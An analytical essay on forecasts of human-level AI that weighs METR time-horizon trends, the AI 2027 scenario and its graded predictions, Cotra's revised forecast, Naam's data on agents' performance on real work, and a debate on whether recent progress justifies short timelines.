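| AI agents complete software tasks of a certain length | METR's tests, though the times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates |
| This length doubles every few months | METR's tests and independent reanalysis |
| It will keep doubling at this pace or faster | An assumption, based on the trend so far |
| Agents do about as well on real work | Mostly an assumption, and the available data count against it |
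| At some length, agents can replace programmers and AI researchers | An assumption, since nobody knows the length |
| AI researchers then quickly extend AI to all other cognitive work | An assumption that nobody has tested |

*METR Time Horizons* calls the current growth in the length of tasks AI can complete "suggestive of" a median wait of three years for AGI. But the trend alone could equally suggest two years or ten, depending on how long a task an AI system must complete to count as AGI. The paper also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, though the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

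METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, which gives some support for extending the trend beyond software. It expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The recent speed-up may be narrower, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

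One milestone in the forecasts by Kokotajlo's group is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that their original method had "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear which time horizon, or task length, corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does.

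They had changed the requirement only a few months earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because he found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 so impressive. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 may well justify the change, but the change rests on a judgement of how capable a model seems, much as many forecasts that human-level AI is far off rest on a sense of how hard the problem is.

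By August the group preferred a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programming. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the method extrapolates the growth of u − 1 until it reaches the level of an automated coder. This avoids the puzzle about time horizons, but someone still has to decide how large a speed-up is enough. The milestone is also hard to observe, since no company will have to choose between all its engineers and all its AI.

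### The curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

d · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

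months. However large n is, the total never exceeds 10d. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal argued in a long LessWrong post that this curve's built-in acceleration was largely responsible for the early date, that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that a graph the group had shared didn't match its own model. The formula shows why the acceleration matters. Suppose the goal is a thousand times the present horizon, or ten doublings. The curve gets there in 29 months. If the starting measurement is a thousand times too high, the goal needs twenty doublings, and the curve gets there in 40 months. The error delays the date by less than a year, whereas with a constant doubling time it would add almost four years.

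The group expects acceleration mainly for conceptual reasons. An AI that could finish any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. Longer projects may also require few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. These are reasons to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but not to expect it to start steepening now or to steepen by 10% each time.

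METR's data don't show such a curve so far. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in a finite time. The doubling time later fell from seven months to about four, but this could be a single change caused by reinforcement learning. If each doubling since January 2026 had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have dropped from 3.6 months to about 2.6 by November, but the reported figure was still 3.6. Both reported figures are averages over longer periods, so a recent change might not show up in them.

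The critic was right about the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, acknowledge that it contained an error. METR's 80% horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace of the curve they say they intended, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they published. Readers had only the published curve, and in August 2025 one noted on LessWrong that it showed 4 hours for the end of the year, while GPT-5 had just managed 25 minutes. METR did not report a horizon as long as 3.1 hours until May 2026.

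### Grading the first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of events with the rest of the scenario's 2025 predictions. For instance, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out, and the scenario predicted that leading valuations would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's valuation reached that level by October, so it grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

Across all the numerical predictions, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. The median over individual predictions in February was higher, at 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it was a worse indicator. They also published every prediction with its outcome.

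Some of the scenario's figures were too high and others too low. The best score on a test of software repairs was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions came true, including one that AI assistants able to order food would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find regular users.

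In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the 65% version to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

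All of this assumes that the scenario gets the events and their order right and is wrong only about the speed. The grades can't test that assumption, because nearly everything graded so far happens before AI takes over AI research. The most relevant early measure, how much AI was speeding up research, was well behind the scenario. By the end of 2025, the forecasters' estimate of it had only reached about the level they had assumed for the scenario's opening.

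That judgement reversed in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

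| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

A forecaster should respond to evidence, and Kokotajlo's group had moved its dates later as well as earlier. But the November revision relies heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI accounts for the same share across that range, its speed-up is between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Besides the redactions, METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. Kokotajlo's group couldn't see most of that evidence,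 yet it published within days and expressed a lot of confidence, warning of possible modelling errors but calling them very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

### Cotra's correction

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, set an example of how to treat a failed forecast in March 2026. Less than two months after forecasting a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, she gave that forecast up. She drew on METR's new estimate for Opus 4.6, which was imprecise, and on the model's results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

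The correction may turn out to be less accurate than the forecast it replaced. METR's November update put the best models at about 40 hours, a working week. By that measure, her original median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her corrected forecast of 100 hours is too high by a factor of 2.5. Newer models may do better before the year ends, and METR's estimates for such long tasks are rough. Even so, one of the field's most experienced forecasters has had trouble predicting the best-known trend in AI ten months ahead.

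Cotra also doubted that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. A month-long project is a collection of smaller jobs that a team can share, while debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers, split up a project of any size and hand out the pieces. The next few doublings in task length would then matter far more than the previous few. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her argument is still one of the better reasons to think that the required horizon could be weeks instead of years, and companies can test it now by giving large projects to teams of agents.

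### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that the trend fails at an earlier step, because agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can grade, so they leave out much of what makes real work messy. Naam took his figures for real work from OpenAI's November report and the published description of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The *AI 2027* scenario overshot those figures by factors of 111 and 114, while extrapolations of METR's chart overshot them by factors of 33 and 41.

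News reports on OpenAI's data describe the same unevenness. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those successes required people to step in at least once.

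A test run outside the two companies supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam's largest ratios are less secure. To show that the gap is growing, Naam compares the companies' figures with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September, which gives ratios of 133 and 177. That horizon was converted from scores on Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR. METR's published figure in May was 3.1 hours, and doubling every four months would have raised it to about 6 by September. The November update suggests a similar figure, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and a fifth of a working week is 8 hours. A horizon of 6 to 8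 hours is 30 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes in September, which is close to Naam's smaller ratios.

Critics have objected that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Naam answers all three objections in an addendum. The last could matter a great deal when the threshold is 80% success. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand over can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the instructions are wrong, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to complete all of the others. Part of the gap could therefore come from the tasks rather than the agents. But impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap, given Hong's result and the fact that people repeatedly had to step in.

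The gap's effect on a forecast date depends mostly on how fast horizons grow on real work. Suppose AI can take over programming once its 80% horizon reaches one working year, which is Kokotajlo's requirement from April. The table shows when that would happen, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and starting from November 2026.

| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
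|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, on METR's tasks | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 16 minutes, on work inside OpenAI | 2030 | 2034 | 2039 |

The gap adds only about a year and a half at the fastest growth rate and three to five years at slower ones. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend. This supports the slower rates in the right-hand columns, but four months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate. Naam's data are a good reason to doubt a date of 2027, but even in the slowest case the horizon reaches the requirement in 13 years.

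### An induction that needs support

Better data about real work would still not show whether progress on existing kinds of task leads to human-level AI. Two AI safety researchers, Abram and Tsvi, debated this question in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (LessWrong, 2025). Abram gave roughly even odds that AI capable of rapidly improving itself without limit would exist by 2029. Tsvi replied that nobody had justified treating human-level AI as extremely likely within ten years, but he did not claim that it is far off.

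Tsvi reconstructs the case for an early date as an inference from recent progress. AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, so although they may still do badly at truly novel ones, research will soon overcome that too. Tsvi asks what justifies this inference. Evolution found the many ideas behind human intelligence through an immense search, and people have found few of them so far. Children mostly form concepts for themselves and learn the words afterwards, whereas language models start from what people have already written. A model's success at learning from text might therefore be weak evidence that it can form concepts for itself.

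Abram began by arguing that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Many people find this argument persuasive. Tsvi answered that stopping there would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from human writing. Abram accepted that this defeated the argument as stated.

The replacement was better. Training on human text limits a model to roughly what people can write. Training on people's ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it again. Developers had made two such changes in four years, so Abram expected more of them. This argument extrapolates from past advances, and an estimate based on only two events is weak.

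Another participant objected that although Abram could suggest a remedy for every flaw Tsvi named, flaws nobody had thought of would remain. Abram replied that developers can try again whenever they fail, and that AI can help with the remaining problems before it matches people at everything. Progress could continue this way despite unknown flaws, but Abram gave no way to estimate how long fixing them would take.

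In 2025 Abram conceded that models' attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. AI systems now prove famous conjectures, which supports the induction for mathematics. But Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was unsurprised when models did poorly on open-ended tasks in METR's November tests. If the induction is sound, models should start to produce useful new tests of AI and choose good research questions. Whether they do would be a fairer test of Tsvi's doubt than another proof.

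Abram also acknowledged that talking mostly with Tsvi would lead to a median forecast of decades until superintelligence, while talking mostly with Kokotajlo would lead to one of less than ten years. Someone whose estimate depends this much on whom they talk to has good reason to hold a wide forecast.

### A difference of degree

The best forecasts of imminent human-level AI do better on the checklist than the usual claim that it is far off. They include milestones, probabilities, and predictions for the next year that can turn out to be wrong. When some of those predictions failed, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Cotra said so publicly and changed their forecasts. Critics could find a faulty graph or an unjustified curve because the group had published them, whereas a forecast with no model can't be checked this way.

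Beyond the measured trend, though, they rely on judgement as much as anyone else. They assume that agents good enough at AI research will soon master the rest of human work, just as people who expect a wait of decades assume that missing ideas will take that long to find. No one has tested either assumption. Someone who gave each of the four assumed steps in the table an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would get only 41% for all four. Like Bouchard's six problems, the steps aren't really independent, and AI could reach human level by a route that skips some of them. But the calculation shows that a little doubt about each step can make an early date less likely than not.

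Forecasts therefore meet these standards to different degrees, and how soon they predict human-level AI doesn't determine how well they meet them. Erdil's forecast of a long wait has a stated mechanism and a wide range of dates, so it is closer in method to the AI Futures Project's forecast than to Calo's "between a century and infinity". Someone who is certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2028 because a trend keeps rising has no better grounds than someone who is certain that it can't arrive before 2050.

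Moderate probabilities also need less evidence than extreme ones, but they are harder to refute. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. Its arrival by then would favour the forecaster by 600 to one, while its absence would favour the sceptic by only about 2.5 to one. One year without such a system would therefore be weak evidence against a forecast of imminent AI, and its proponents could maintain the forecast for several years by moving the date each time. Their interim predictions, such as how well agents will do on real work by next December, prevent this from going unnoticed.
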